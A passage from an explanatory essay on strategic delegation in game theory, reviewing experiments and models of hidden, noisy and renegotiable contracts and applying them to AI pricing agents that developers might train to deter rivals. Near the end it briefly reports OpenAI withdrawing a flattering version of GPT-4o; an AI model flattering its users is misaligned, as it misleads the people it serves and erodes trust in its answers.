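| Profit if both owners offer one | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

When managers behaved this way, the owners no longer faced a prisoner's dilemma. In all three versions, an owner earned more without the bonus, whatever the other owner did.

The managers gave up some of their own pay to retaliate. If the manager with the bonus produced 28, the other manager could earn 33 points by producing 16 or 26 points by producing 24. Producing 24 instead of 16 also cut the rival's pay from 67 points to 38. Huck and colleagues suggest that the students disliked earning less than their rivals and were willing to earn less themselves to narrow the gap.

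The researchers also considered whether the owners were simply cooperating, as people often do in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation probably explains part of the result. But in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, people who kept meeting new partners cooperated only about 22% of the time, and less as the experiment went on. Here the owners turned down the bonus more than two thirds of the time in all three versions, and in two of them they did so more often as time passed.

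Later experiments have been more favourable to the theory. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, found that owners distorted their managers' incentives, which made the managers more aggressive. When owners could tie pay to either revenue or performance relative to the rival, they more often chose relative performance.

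Potters and Yang (2019) compared both kinds of market in an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University, reported in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*. Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2, where 1 gave the agent the principal's own goal. A weight of 1.4 made the agent maximise 1.4 times its principal's earnings minus 0.4 times the other principal's, while a weight of 0.6 made the agent value the other principal's earnings positively.

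| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Share of principals' choices above 1 | 73.6% | About 60% |
| Predicted earnings without distortion | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Predicted earnings with distortion | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principals' actual earnings | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With strategic substitutes, the principals on average chose almost exactly the weight the theory predicts and, also as predicted, lost money by doing so. Some agents retaliated against aggressive rivals, as in Berlin, but not enough to make distortion clearly unprofitable. Potters and Yang's principals could also choose any weight in the range, whereas the owners in Berlin had to take the full bonus or none.

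With strategic complements, the theory predicted that principals would make their agents gentler, but most made them more aggressive. Potters and Yang trace this to the agents, who cooperated more than their incentives gave them reason to. A principal whose agent is already cooperative gains little by making it more so, and the large gain that the theory predicted from gentle agents did not appear. Given how the agents responded, the researchers calculate that the best weight would have been about 1.10, which is much closer than 0.6 to what the principals chose.

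Evidence from real companies is more limited. Potters and Yang cite a 2006 study by Kedia, which found that executives' pay depends more on sales and less on profit in industries where firms' actions are strategic substitutes. They caution that it is hard to classify industries this way, and that pay may influence how firms compete as well as the reverse. They also describe a 2018 study by Bloomfield, which found that in industries where firms compete on quantity, revenue-based pay was more common when a few firms dominated the market. This pattern emerged only after companies had to disclose how they paid their executives.

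## What is left of the advantage when the objective is secret?

The pattern in Bloomfield's study fits the idea that a distorted contract works only when rivals can see it. Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) gives a possible reason by showing that, under certain conditions, a game between agents with secret contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game the principals would have played themselves. In the quantity market, each owner then earns 400, as if neither had tried to influence the other.

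The result is weaker when one side moves first and the other can respond. A threat may then succeed without being carried out, even if the rival never sees the contract behind it. Whether it succeeds depends on what the rival believes is in the contract.

### Why a secret bonus unravels

With visible contracts in the quantity market, both owners offer a bonus of 12 per unit, and each firm produces 24 units and earns 288.

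Now suppose the owners sign the contracts in private. Manager 2 can only guess what manager 1's contract says, so it will produce the same amount whatever owner 1 has really signed. If manager 2 expects the usual bonus of 12, it produces 24. The price is 60 minus total output, so firm 1 then earns

(36 − q1) × q1

Here, firm 1's profit is highest, at 324, when it produces 18 units. With the bonus, manager 1 would produce 24 and the firm would earn only 288. Owner 1 can earn the full 324 by secretly dropping the bonus, because a manager who maximises only profit will choose 18.

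The same thing happens at any output the rival might choose. With q_j fixed, a manager with a bonus of L_i produces (60 + L_i − q_j)/2, and the firm earns

[(60 − q_j)² − L_i²]/4

A secret bonus only reduces the owner's profit. A secret bonus of 12 costs the owner 36 whatever the rival produces, and so would a secret penalty of 12. A visible bonus helps the owner only because it makes the rival produce less.

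Owner 2 can do this calculation too, so neither firm should expect the other to produce 24. If manager 2 has no bonus and expects firm 1 to produce 18, firm 2 produces 21. Firm 1's best response to 21 is 19.5, firm 2's best response to that is 20.25, and further responses bring both outputs closer to 20. Producing 20 each is the only pair of outputs at which neither owner gains from a secret change.

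A single owner can't gain an advantage by announcing a bonus either. If owner 1 announced a bonus of 15 and firm 2 believed it, firm 2 would cut back to 15 units. Owner 1 would then earn 450 by keeping its word and about 506 by secretly breaking it. Firm 2 can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) explain the general argument similarly in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. Because the rival can't adapt its behaviour to a contract it can't see, the principal does best with a contract that makes the agent respond to the rival exactly as the principal would want. The rival responds to that behaviour, and the outcome is the same as it would be without agents.

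Secrecy also removes the distortion in the price market, where each owner penalised its manager about 0.55 per sale to keep prices up. An owner who secretly dropped the penalty would gain about 0.15 if the rival kept charging 4.36. Both prices would then fall back to 4.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit with visible contracts | 288 | 33.3 |
| Each firm's profit with secret contracts | 400 | 32 |
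| Gain from secretly dropping the distortion | 36 | About 0.15 |
| Price with visible contracts | 12 | 4.36 |
| Price with secret contracts | 20 | 4 |

Secrecy thus frees the owners in the quantity market from their prisoner's dilemma but leaves their customers worse off. In the price market, customers benefit and the owners lose a little. In either market, an owner gains no advantage over its rival by distorting a contract in secret.

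### Contracts that serve another purpose

Katz's result rests on two conditions. First, the principal and the agent, such as an owner and a manager, must have the same preferences over income and effort. Second, everyone must know, and know that the others know, that some contract solves the standard problems between them, which are that the owner often can't see how hard the manager works and that the manager may be less willing to bear risk. The owner can then make the manager act exactly as the owner would, and rivals can predict the manager's behaviour from the owner's interests.

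Katz thinks these conditions typically do not hold. When they fail, terms the owner wrote only to motivate the manager or share risk may also commit the manager in dealings with rivals, even though the rivals can't see those terms.

Suppose manager 1 could save the firm 50 a year in fixed costs by working harder, but will do so only for a bonus of at least 12 per unit. If owner 1 secretly dropped the bonus, the firm would earn 36 more from sales but lose the 50 in savings, so the owner keeps it. A rival who knows about the cost problem can work this out without seeing the contract. Manager 1 then produces 28, manager 2 cuts back to 16, and firm 1 earns 448 from sales instead of 400, on top of the 50 it saves. If harder work saved only 30, the owner would drop the bonus, and a well-informed rival would expect that.

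Risk can have a similar effect. A firm whose costs swing unpredictably might tie its manager's pay to revenue, so that the manager doesn't suffer for events outside their control. A manager paid this way will tend to produce more than the owner would, because higher revenue raises their pay and higher costs don't reduce it. Rivals who know the industry may well guess how such a firm pays its managers.

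In *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, Baik and Kim (2014) study two players who compete for a prize by hiring delegates to make the effort for them, as the two sides in a lawsuit hire lawyers. Each player needs the delegate's effort and so has to offer a reward for winning, even when the contract is secret. Baik and Kim find that secrecy does change the amounts, and that the gap between what the two delegates stand to earn is narrower when neither side can see the other's contract.

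Developer A's pricing agent might fall under this exception. A might reward the agent for market share because A can measure that every day, whereas a price's effect on long-run profit takes years to appear. If replacing this reward would cost A more than it gained, B could expect an aggressive agent without seeing the reward function. But B would have to know a good deal about A's engineering problems, which A could also keep secret.

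### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A secret bonus in the quantity market costs the owner 36 because the manager actually produces too much. A successful threat costs the principal nothing because the event that would trigger it never happens, so the principal has no incentive to secretly replace the contract that backs the threat with a milder one.

Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with an ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, while a high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything.

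A responder who plays in person will accept a low offer, because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer offers little. In another Nash equilibrium, the proposer makes a high offer because the responder plans to reject a low one. This equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect, because the responder wouldn't want to reject a low offer once it was made.

Now the responder can hire an agent under one of two contracts. The weak contract pays the agent for accepting any offer. The tough contract pays the agent only for accepting a high offer or rejecting a low one. Koçkesen and Ok's analysis applies as long as the agent's pay and the cost of hiring total less than $4. The table uses a total of $1 and lists what the proposer receives, followed by what the responder receives.

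| | Low offer | High offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Responder plays in person** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent with a weak contract** | 5, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent with a tough contract** | 0, −1 | 1, 4 |

If the proposer could see the contract, the responder would choose the tough one, the proposer would make a high offer, and the responder would keep $4. If the proposer can see that there is an agent but cannot see the contract, the better offer depends on p, the probability that the proposer assigns to the tough contract. A low offer earns the proposer $5(1 − p) on average, and a high offer earns $1 for certain, so the high offer is at least as good if p is 4/5 or more.

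In one equilibrium, the responder hires an agent, chooses the tough contract at least 80% of the time, and receives a high offer. Switching secretly to the weak contract would not benefit the responder, who gets $4 from a high offer under either contract.

But there is also an equilibrium in which the responder plays in person and accepts a low offer. If an agent did appear, the proposer would think there was at least a one-in-five chance that the agent's contract was weak. With the costs assumed here, the proposer would have to make a low offer at least three quarters of the time, which is enough to make hiring an agent a bad idea for the responder.

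Neither equilibrium contradicts Katz, because both outcomes were already Nash equilibrium outcomes of the game without agents. The hidden contract only makes it possible to reach the one that had depended on an empty threat. Visible contracts can also produce outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the game without managers. In the quantity market, these include both managers producing 24, or one producing 30 and the other 15.

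Koçkesen and Ok prove a general version for games in which two players move in turn and see each other's moves. They assume that one player can hire an agent and can't renegotiate the contract once the game has started. If hiring is cheap enough, any Nash equilibrium payoff that is at least as good for that player as playing in person becomes available, provided the equilibrium doesn't depend on an empty threat by the other player. When firms choose their outputs simultaneously and there is only one Nash equilibrium, a hidden contract can't make any other outcome available.

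The order of moves also determines who can benefit. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity market chooses its output first and firm 2 responds. Without contracts, firm 1 produces 30 and earns 450, while firm 2 produces 15 and earns 225. Firm 1 gains nothing from a hidden contract, because it already gets the best result it can.

Firm 2 could hire a manager whose contract rewards profit if firm 1 produces 15 units or fewer, and otherwise rewards producing enough to drive the price to zero. If firm 1 believes these are the terms, it produces 15 units. Firm 2 then produces 22.5 and earns about 506, while firm 1 earns 337.5. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that in markets like this the follower will generally delegate and the leader will not.

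B's decision about entering A's market has the same structure. B would lose 1 in a price war and gain 2 otherwise, so it should stay out if it thinks the probability of a price cut is more than two thirds. A then earns 5 and avoids the cost of the price war its aggressive agent would have started. If B thinks a price cut is less likely than that, it enters, and A would rather have an ordinary agent. B could therefore be right to expect either kind of agent, and the profits alone don't determine which.

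### What the rival can infer from an agent

Koçkesen and Ok try to settle it with forward induction, which means treating a player's earlier choice as evidence of what that player intends to do next. They illustrate the idea with a game in which player 1 can either take a payoff of 2 or play a matching game with player 2. If both choose the first option, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they fail to match, neither gets anything. If player 1 turns down a certain 2, they presumably hope for 3, so player 2 should choose the first option.

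The proposer in the ultimatum game can reason similarly. The responder could have had $1 by playing in person, but would get nothing after paying for the agent if the proposer expected a weak contract and made a low offer. A responder who hires an agent must therefore be counting on a high offer, which the proposer has reason to make only if the contract is likely to be tough. So the proposer concludes that the contract is tough and makes the high offer. A responder who foresees this will hire an agent.

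Under a formal version of this reasoning, Koçkesen and Ok prove that the player who can delegate always does so if hiring is cheap enough and a better Nash equilibrium outcome is available. As before, that outcome can't depend on an empty threat by the other side. This is much stronger than the claim that a hidden contract might work.

The argument depends on how the proposer explains an agent it did not expect to meet. If it thinks the responder made a random mistake, it may assume the contract is probably weak. If it thinks the responder is deliberately playing the other equilibrium, it should assume the contract is tough. Koçkesen and Ok find the second explanation more convincing, since hiring an agent takes money and thought and is unlikely to happen by accident.

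This is a judgement about people and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Van Damme's existing test for forward induction gives Koçkesen and Ok the answer they want in the ultimatum game only when players can't randomise their choices. They had to devise a stronger test, which requires a player who meets an unexpected agent to hold the beliefs that go with some equilibrium in which the agent would have been present.

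Another common way of choosing between equilibria gives the opposite answer. In the table above, the tough contract is never better for the responder than the weak one, and after a low offer it is worse. If the proposer assumes that the responder will therefore avoid the tough contract, it will expect the weak one and make a low offer. The responder would then do better to play in person.

Koçkesen and Ok, whose argument is about completely hidden contracts, acknowledge this problem and point out that it disappears if there is even a very small chance that the proposer will see the contract. When the proposer does see it, the responder gets $4 with the tough contract and nothing with the weak one, so the responder has a reason to choose the tough one.

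Experiments aren't very reassuring either. According to Koçkesen and Ok, Cooper and colleagues tested the matching game in 1993 and found only mixed support for forward induction, even though player 2's inference in that game is about as simple as such inferences get, since everyone can see the 2 that player 1 gave up.

The inference is also weaker if the responder might have hired the agent for some other reason. Koçkesen and Ok exclude this possibility by assuming that the responder has no other use for their time. But many businesses hire negotiators to save time or because the negotiators are better at the job. Similarly, if A has thousands of prices to set, it may use an AI pricing agent because the agent is cheaper than a team of analysts, so B can't conclude from this that A wants to frighten anyone.

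Hidden contracts can also affect the outcome of some simultaneous games that have more than one Nash equilibrium. In the matching game without the certain 2, one equilibrium gives the players 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Koçkesen and Ok find that if player 1 can visibly hire an agent at a low cost, their version of forward induction selects the outcome player 1 prefers. Player 1 may not need to hire the agent to get that outcome.

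### When both sides can hire agents

*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts. It shows that these contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than their individually rational payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them. Both players may end up better off than in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

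Suppose A is deciding whether to license its model to B for royalties. B could then pay what it owes or underpay. If B underpays, A must either tolerate it or cut B off.

| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to license the model | 1 | 1 |
| B pays in full | 3 | 3 |
| B underpays and A puts up with it | 0 | 5 |
| B underpays and A cuts it off | −1 | 0 |

If A manages the licence itself, it will tolerate underpayment, because that leaves it with 0 and cutting B off would leave it with −1. B would therefore underpay. A expects this and refuses the licence, so both get 1. If A instead hands enforcement to an agent whose contract B cannot see, B pays in full as long as it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the agent would cut it off, and both get 3. The agent then never has to cut B off, so A has no reason to secretly make the contract milder.

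However, this makes the outcome harder to predict. B might believe that A's agent is as forgiving as A, in which case A is right to refuse the licence. Koçkesen and Ok report a weaker result when both players can delegate. Under some further conditions, forward induction implies that at least one player will hire an agent, but it does not determine which.

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also found situations in which hidden delegation is beneficial even though the players could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends partly on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions. A responder can use incentives by offering to pay the agent according to the result, as in the tough contract, or instructions by ordering the agent to reject every low offer. Such an order can be very precise, but the proposer has to believe that the responder gave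 it and that the agent will obey.

Fershtman and Kalai found that repetition matters too. It could help the responder in the ultimatum game. When the agent rejects a low offer, the responder loses $1. If the rejection convinces the proposer to make a high offer in the next round, the responder gets $5 instead of $1, which more than makes up for the loss. A proposer who meets the agent only once has no past behaviour to go on.

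The last factor in their analysis is the probability that a rival will observe the delegation. This probability can range from zero, when the contract stays completely secret, to one, when everyone can read it.

### An experiment with hidden delegates

People's beliefs about hidden agents may be less favourable than the theory requires. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, tested this in an ultimatum game experiment in which either the proposer or the responder could have a delegate. Unobserved delegation by the responder reduced the responder's share of the money. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer.

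In the terms of the earlier example, the proposers seem to have underestimated the probability of a tough contract, possibly because an unfair offer is less insulting to someone who is bargaining for someone else. The responder's readiness to reject a bad offer out of anger may be a better threat than any contract the proposer can't see.

The result does not fit the theory well. Katz's account implies that hidden delegation would make no difference to the outcome. Koçkesen and Ok's account implies that it would help the responder if hiring the delegate was optional, because a responder who expected to do worse with a delegate would have played in person.

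Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment did not test their model, because its contracts were different and the player who delegated could not choose to play in person. The second objection can apply only to responders, since Fershtman and Gneezy also report results for proposers who could choose whether to use a delegate. But forward induction depends on the responder's choice, and if a responder has to use a delegate, the proposer learns nothing from meeting one. The proposers' low opinion of the delegates is therefore evidence of what people assume without a signal, and they might have thought differently if the responder had deliberately paid to hire one.

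Proposers who used delegates, however, increased their share, whether the delegate was optional or compulsory. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer already moves first and in theory needs no help to get the larger share. Huck and colleagues mention a possible explanation in their summary of the experiment: responders may be less inclined to punish a proposer when this would also hurt the delegate. Most strategic models leave out this effect, because in them only the delegate cares about the delegate's welfare.

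Every contract in Huck and colleagues' experiment was public, so it can't show how much of the advantage remains when the contract is secret. In a better test, responders would choose between playing in person and paying for an agent with either the tough or the weak contract. The proposer would see whether the responder had hired an agent, but not which contract the agent had. Koçkesen and Ok proposed to run an experiment like this.

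B may make the same assumption as Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers and expect a hidden pricing agent to be more accommodating than developer A's own managers. B would then be more likely to enter the market. If A has secretly trained the agent to fight, B's entry would start the price war that the training was meant to prevent.

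## What if rivals see the objective imperfectly, or it can be changed later?

Developer B will usually know something, but not everything, about developer A's agent. It may have a leaked document, the results of its own tests, or a regulator's statement that is probably right. A fairly reliable signal probably gives A most of the benefit of a visible contract, as long as the errors are random. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), by the economist Kyle Bagwell, argued that even a tiny chance of error removes the whole benefit, but later theory and experiments mostly support the first view. A more serious problem for AI developers is that B may see today's objective perfectly and still not know what A will be running next week.

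### When the signal is sometimes wrong

In Bagwell's example, a leader moves first and a follower gets a signal of what the leader did. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, lists the payoffs and computes every equilibrium. In the table below, A is the leader and chooses which agent to train, while B is an established competitor that can hold back or expand. A's payoff is listed first.

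| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains an aggressive agent** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A trains an ordinary agent** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B sees nothing, A does better training an ordinary agent whatever B does, so B expands and each earns 4. If B sees the agent clearly, it holds back against an aggressive one and expands against an ordinary one, so A trains the aggressive agent and earns 5.

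Now suppose that B's signal is wrong with probability e. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, A trains an ordinary agent, B expands whatever the signal, and A earns 4. This holds whether the signal is wrong once in ten times or once in a million, because B is certain what A has trained and puts any contrary signal down to error. If B were certain that the agent was aggressive, it would hold back even after a signal of "ordinary". A could then train an ordinary agent and earn 6, so B's certainty would be mistaken. If B is certain that the agent is ordinary, it expands even after a signal of "aggressive", and A's best choice is an ordinary agent.

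The argument works because A would gain by secretly switching to an ordinary agent. When a threat keeps B out of the market, A gains nothing by switching, so the threat can still succeed when B sees the objective imperfectly, just as it can when the contract is hidden.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) object in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. They show that when the noise is small, his game also has an equilibrium very close to the one with perfect visibility, where A trains the aggressive agent with probability 1 − e.

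In 10,000 such games with an error rate of 5%, A trains an aggressive agent in 9,500, and 475 of these produce the wrong signal, "ordinary". A trains an ordinary agent in the other 500, and 475 of these correctly produce the same signal. When B sees "ordinary", A's agent is therefore equally likely to be aggressive or ordinary. B earns 2.5 on average whether it holds back or expands, so it is willing to do either. When B sees "aggressive", the signal is almost certainly right, and B holds back.

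B's choice after an "ordinary" signal must also leave A indifferent between the two agents. This happens when B holds back with probability

(1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e)

which is 4/9 at an error rate of 5%. An aggressive agent then makes B hold back 97.2% of the time, and A earns 3 + 2 × 0.972, or about 4.94. An ordinary agent makes B hold back 47.2% of the time, and A earns 4 + 2 × 0.472, which is the same.

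The game has a third equilibrium, in which A trains an aggressive agent only with probability e. The table shows A's payoff in each equilibrium.

| Error rate | No randomising | A is usually ordinary | A is usually aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| 5% | 4 | 4.06 | 4.94 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.13 | 4.88 |
| 25% | 4 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Turocy finds that the favourable equilibrium still exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. A rough signal can therefore help A a good deal if both sides expect this equilibrium.

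It is less obvious why they should. A has to train the ordinary agent exactly often enough to keep B interested in the signal, even though A doesn't care which agent it trains. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this outcome. But *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) mentions a study by Oechssler and Schlag in which almost all the learning and evolutionary processes considered led to the outcome without commitment.

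Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, gives a more natural reason for B to pay attention to the signal. In this model, the leader knows something about itself that the follower doesn't, such as its costs. Leaders who differ in this way behave differently, so the follower can learn something from the signal even if no leader randomises.

For example, suppose Bagwell's game is changed so that there is a 10% chance that A cannot train an aggressive agent and a 10% chance that it would train one in any circumstances. If the signal is wrong 5% of the time, a signal of either "ordinary" or "aggressive" is now more likely to be right than wrong, whatever a typical A does, so B follows it. A typical A then earns 4.9 by training the aggressive agent and 4.1 by training the ordinary one, so it chooses the aggressive one without randomising.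 This works because B is more uncertain about A than about the signal. Maggi's result has one exception, a possible range of cases in which different leaders all do the same thing and B again learns nothing from the signal.

B would normally have doubts of this kind about an AI developer, because B is unlikely to know how much A's managers care about market share or whether A's engineers can train an agent to pursue it reliably.

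### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game with the same structure and cash payoffs. A leader wrote a choice on a sticker and put it in an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside and chose before opening the envelope. Each leader met a new follower in every round.

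| | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors, five rounds | 10% errors, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who committed in the first round | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| Leaders who committed in the last round | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 11 |
| Leader committed and follower gave way, all rounds | 69% | 74% | 47% | 61% |
| Neither happened, all rounds | 22% | 13% | 40% | 24% |

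Commitment was slightly more successful with 1% errors than with none. Huck and Müller suspect that the students in the version without errors got bored, since several leaders switched to a worse choice for no apparent reason, while the envelopes kept the others interested. With 10% errors, most leaders began as Bagwell's theory predicts, but changed their minds once they saw how followers behaved. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the choice itself, ignoring only 16 of the 212 noisy signals that the leader had committed.

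This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a little noise destroys commitment, at least for people who have had some practice. But the chips made errors at random, and everyone knew how often. If A could influence what was written on the envelope, B would have much less reason to trust it. A misleading demonstration or a selectively edited document differs from noise in Bagwell's sense because A chooses the error to its own advantage.

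A signal that is sometimes missing is less of a problem than one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose B sees A's agent perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If B expects an aggressive agent, A earns 5 by training one. If A trained an ordinary agent instead, it would earn 4 if B saw it and 6 if not, an average of 6 − 2p. This is no more than 5 when p is at least one half, so commitment then works without randomising.

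When the choice is continuous, the benefit of choosing first grows smoothly with the chance that the rival sees the choice. In the quantity market, a firm that chooses its output first earns 400 if its rival never sees the choice, 432 if the rival sees it half the time, and 450 if the rival always sees it. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, experiments by Güth and colleagues and by Fischer and colleagues roughly confirm this pattern. A leak that the developer confirms, such as the leak of Anthropic's constitution, is closer to this case than to Bagwell's, because competitors may miss it but have little reason to doubt it.

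### When rivals have to pay to look

Observation also takes effort. B might need to run thousands of simulated negotiations or pay an auditor, and it will do so only if the answer is worth the effort. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that this creates the same paradox as noise. If B is sure what A has done, it has no reason to look. But if B doesn't look, A can secretly do as it likes, so A loses its advantage.

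Randomising helps here too. Suppose looking lowers B's payoff by 0.05 in Bagwell's game. In one equilibrium, A trains the aggressive agent 95% of the time, and B looks half the time and holds back without looking the other half. On average, B earns 2.05 whether it looks or not, and A earns 5 with either agent, so A keeps the full value of commitment.

In Morgan and Várdy (2005), *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, this solution disappears. The players compete for a prize, such as a favourable law, and can spend any amount on it. The first player always has a single best amount to spend, so has no reason to randomise. The second player can work out that amount, so never pays to see it. Any cost of looking, however small, therefore gives the same outcome as if both players had moved at the same time. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), also by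 Morgan and Várdy, extends the result to standard models in which firms compete on quantity or price. In the quantity market, a one-cent fee for looking would reduce the first firm's profit from 450 to 400.

This result depends on players who reason perfectly and know that others do too. If firm 2 thinks firm 1 is equally likely to produce 16 or 24 units, rather than certain to produce 20, it can earn 404 on average by looking and 400 by not looking, so it would pay up to 4 to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* notes that commitment regains its value when players are prone to mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy, summarised by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

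Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude from this literature that when the follower is free to ignore the information, the leader benefits from commitment only if the information is valuable to the follower. They add that it usually is outside the models, because people are hardly ever certain what someone else has done before they check.

In Bagwell's game, the follower, B, earns 4 if A knows that B can't look, and only 2 if A knows that it can. B would therefore like A to know that it isn't looking, but once A has trained its agent, B does better to look in secret. B is hurt by A's knowledge that it is informed, so a company in B's position might examine a competitor's agent thoroughly and say nothing about it.

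Morgan and Várdy also compare two things a rival might pay to see. In the contests above, the second player sees how much effort the first has made. In what they call a tournament, the second player sees the result of that effort, which also depends on luck. A long jumper, for example, sees how far a rival has jumped. Luck makes the result worth looking at even if the effort was entirely predictable, so the first player keeps the whole value of commitment if the cost of looking is low enough.

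Training an AI model seems to resemble the long jump in this respect. Even A can't be sure what an objective will produce, as OpenAI found with the goblins. So B has good reason to test A's finished agent, even if A's choice of reward was entirely predictable, and this gives A more reason to care what B will find. This favours committing through an agent that rivals can test over committing through a published description of its reward.

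### Why a contract that can be changed may deter nobody

So far A has chosen an agent once and kept it. Suppose B can read the contract perfectly, but A can change it after B has acted.

In the original entry example, A earns 0 from a price war and 2 from keeping its price, while B loses 1 in a price war and gains 2 otherwise. Suppose A publicly signs a contract to pay an investor 2.5 if B enters and A does not cut its price. A would then rather fight and earn 0 than keep its price and lose 0.5. If the contract were final, B would stay out.

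If B enters anyway, though, A and the investor both do better by cancelling the contract. Under its terms, A fights and the investor gets nothing. If A pays the investor 1 to cancel it, each ends up with 1. B can foresee this, so the contract doesn't stop it from entering.

In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen use an entry game of this kind to show that some obstacle to renegotiation is necessary. They study one such obstacle, information that only one party to the contract has. Suppose A's costs may be low or high, and only A knows which. The following profits fit their assumptions.

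| | A's profit in a price war | A's profit if it keeps its price | Gain from avoiding a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has low costs | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A has high costs | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If A again promised the investor 2.5 for keeping its price, A would fight with either level of costs. The investor would then receive nothing, so it would accept any payment to cancel the contract.

A smaller promise of 1.5 works better. If A's costs are low, it still fights, because not fighting would gain it only 1 and require it to pay the investor 1.5. If its costs are high, it keeps its price and pays the investor. Now suppose B has entered and A offers the investor 0.8 to cancel the contract. By accepting, the investor gains 0.8 if A's costs are low, because A would otherwise fight and pay nothing, but loses 0.7 if they are high, because A would otherwise pay the full 1.5. An investor who suspects that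 only a high-cost company would make this offer will refuse it, so a low-cost company has to fight.

The contract therefore survives by letting A give in when fighting would hurt A most. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that when B can see the contract, it always stays out if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that A's costs are low, and always enters if it thinks the chance is lower. When B can't see the contract, it may enter even if it thinks the chance is above two thirds, because it may expect A to give in.

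This result depends heavily on the investor's suspicion. If the investor thought that the offer was equally attractive to both kinds of company, and that 70% of companies had low costs, accepting 0.8 would earn it 0.35 on average. Under the theory, the investor can be suspicious enough to refuse, but doesn't have to be.

Gerratana and Koçkesen build on earlier work that similarly relied on private information. Dewatripont applied it to an entry game in 1988, and Caillaud, Jullien and Picard applied it to a model of competing organisations in 1995. Gerratana and Koçkesen extend the analysis from entry to a much wider range of games and let the informed party propose the new contract. They also cite a 1993 paper by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which the obstacle to a new contract is that the parties can't freely transfer benefits to each other. If A couldn't compensate the investor, the original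 contract would stand.

Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, study firms that hand decisions to other firms, as a manufacturer might leave retail prices to its dealers. They find that delegation can be a credible commitment even when rivals can't see the contracts or the parties can renegotiate them, but only if there are several agents with separate owners. Each dealer knows that the manufacturer might later change another dealer's terms, which limits the contracts the dealer will accept. Delegation can then make the group more or less aggressive, depending on how the dealers compete.

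Running a thousand copies of its pricing agent would not meet this condition, because A would own them all. Licensing the agent to several independent sellers would come closer, since each would have its own money at stake and could reject terms that left it exposed.

### Retraining is renegotiation without a second party

A needs the agreement of an investor or a dealer to change a contract with them, but it can change an AI agent without the agent's agreement. If A regrets having trained its agent to fight for market share, it can retrain the agent, replace it with an older version, or add a line to its instructions, all without sharing the gains with anyone. The private information that protects Gerratana and Koçkesen's contract gives no protection here, because there is no other party who might be suspicious of the change. On its own, an AI agent is therefore a worse commitment device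 than a human manager with the same goal, even if B can read the training objective in full.

Such changes can be quick. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and system prompts can change even faster. In May 2025 xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, after which Grok raised claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then published Grok's system prompts. Competitors can read them but can't tell from the published text whether xAI is currently using it.

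Many developers let business customers choose a dated version of a model, so that an update doesn't disrupt their products. A developer that broke this promise of stability would annoy those customers. But if A uses an agent only to set its own prices, no customers rely on the agent staying the same, so A could replace it without anyone complaining.

The speed of a change matters because B cares about how long a price war would last. Suppose that B's profits of −1 and 2 are for the first year after it enters, and that A fights for a fraction t of the year before switching to an ordinary agent. B then earns

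−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

B gains from entering if t is less than two thirds, so to keep B out, A would have to be unable to change its agent for at least eight months. If A could retrain the agent over a weekend, B should mostly ignore the agent and consider what A itself would want once B had entered.

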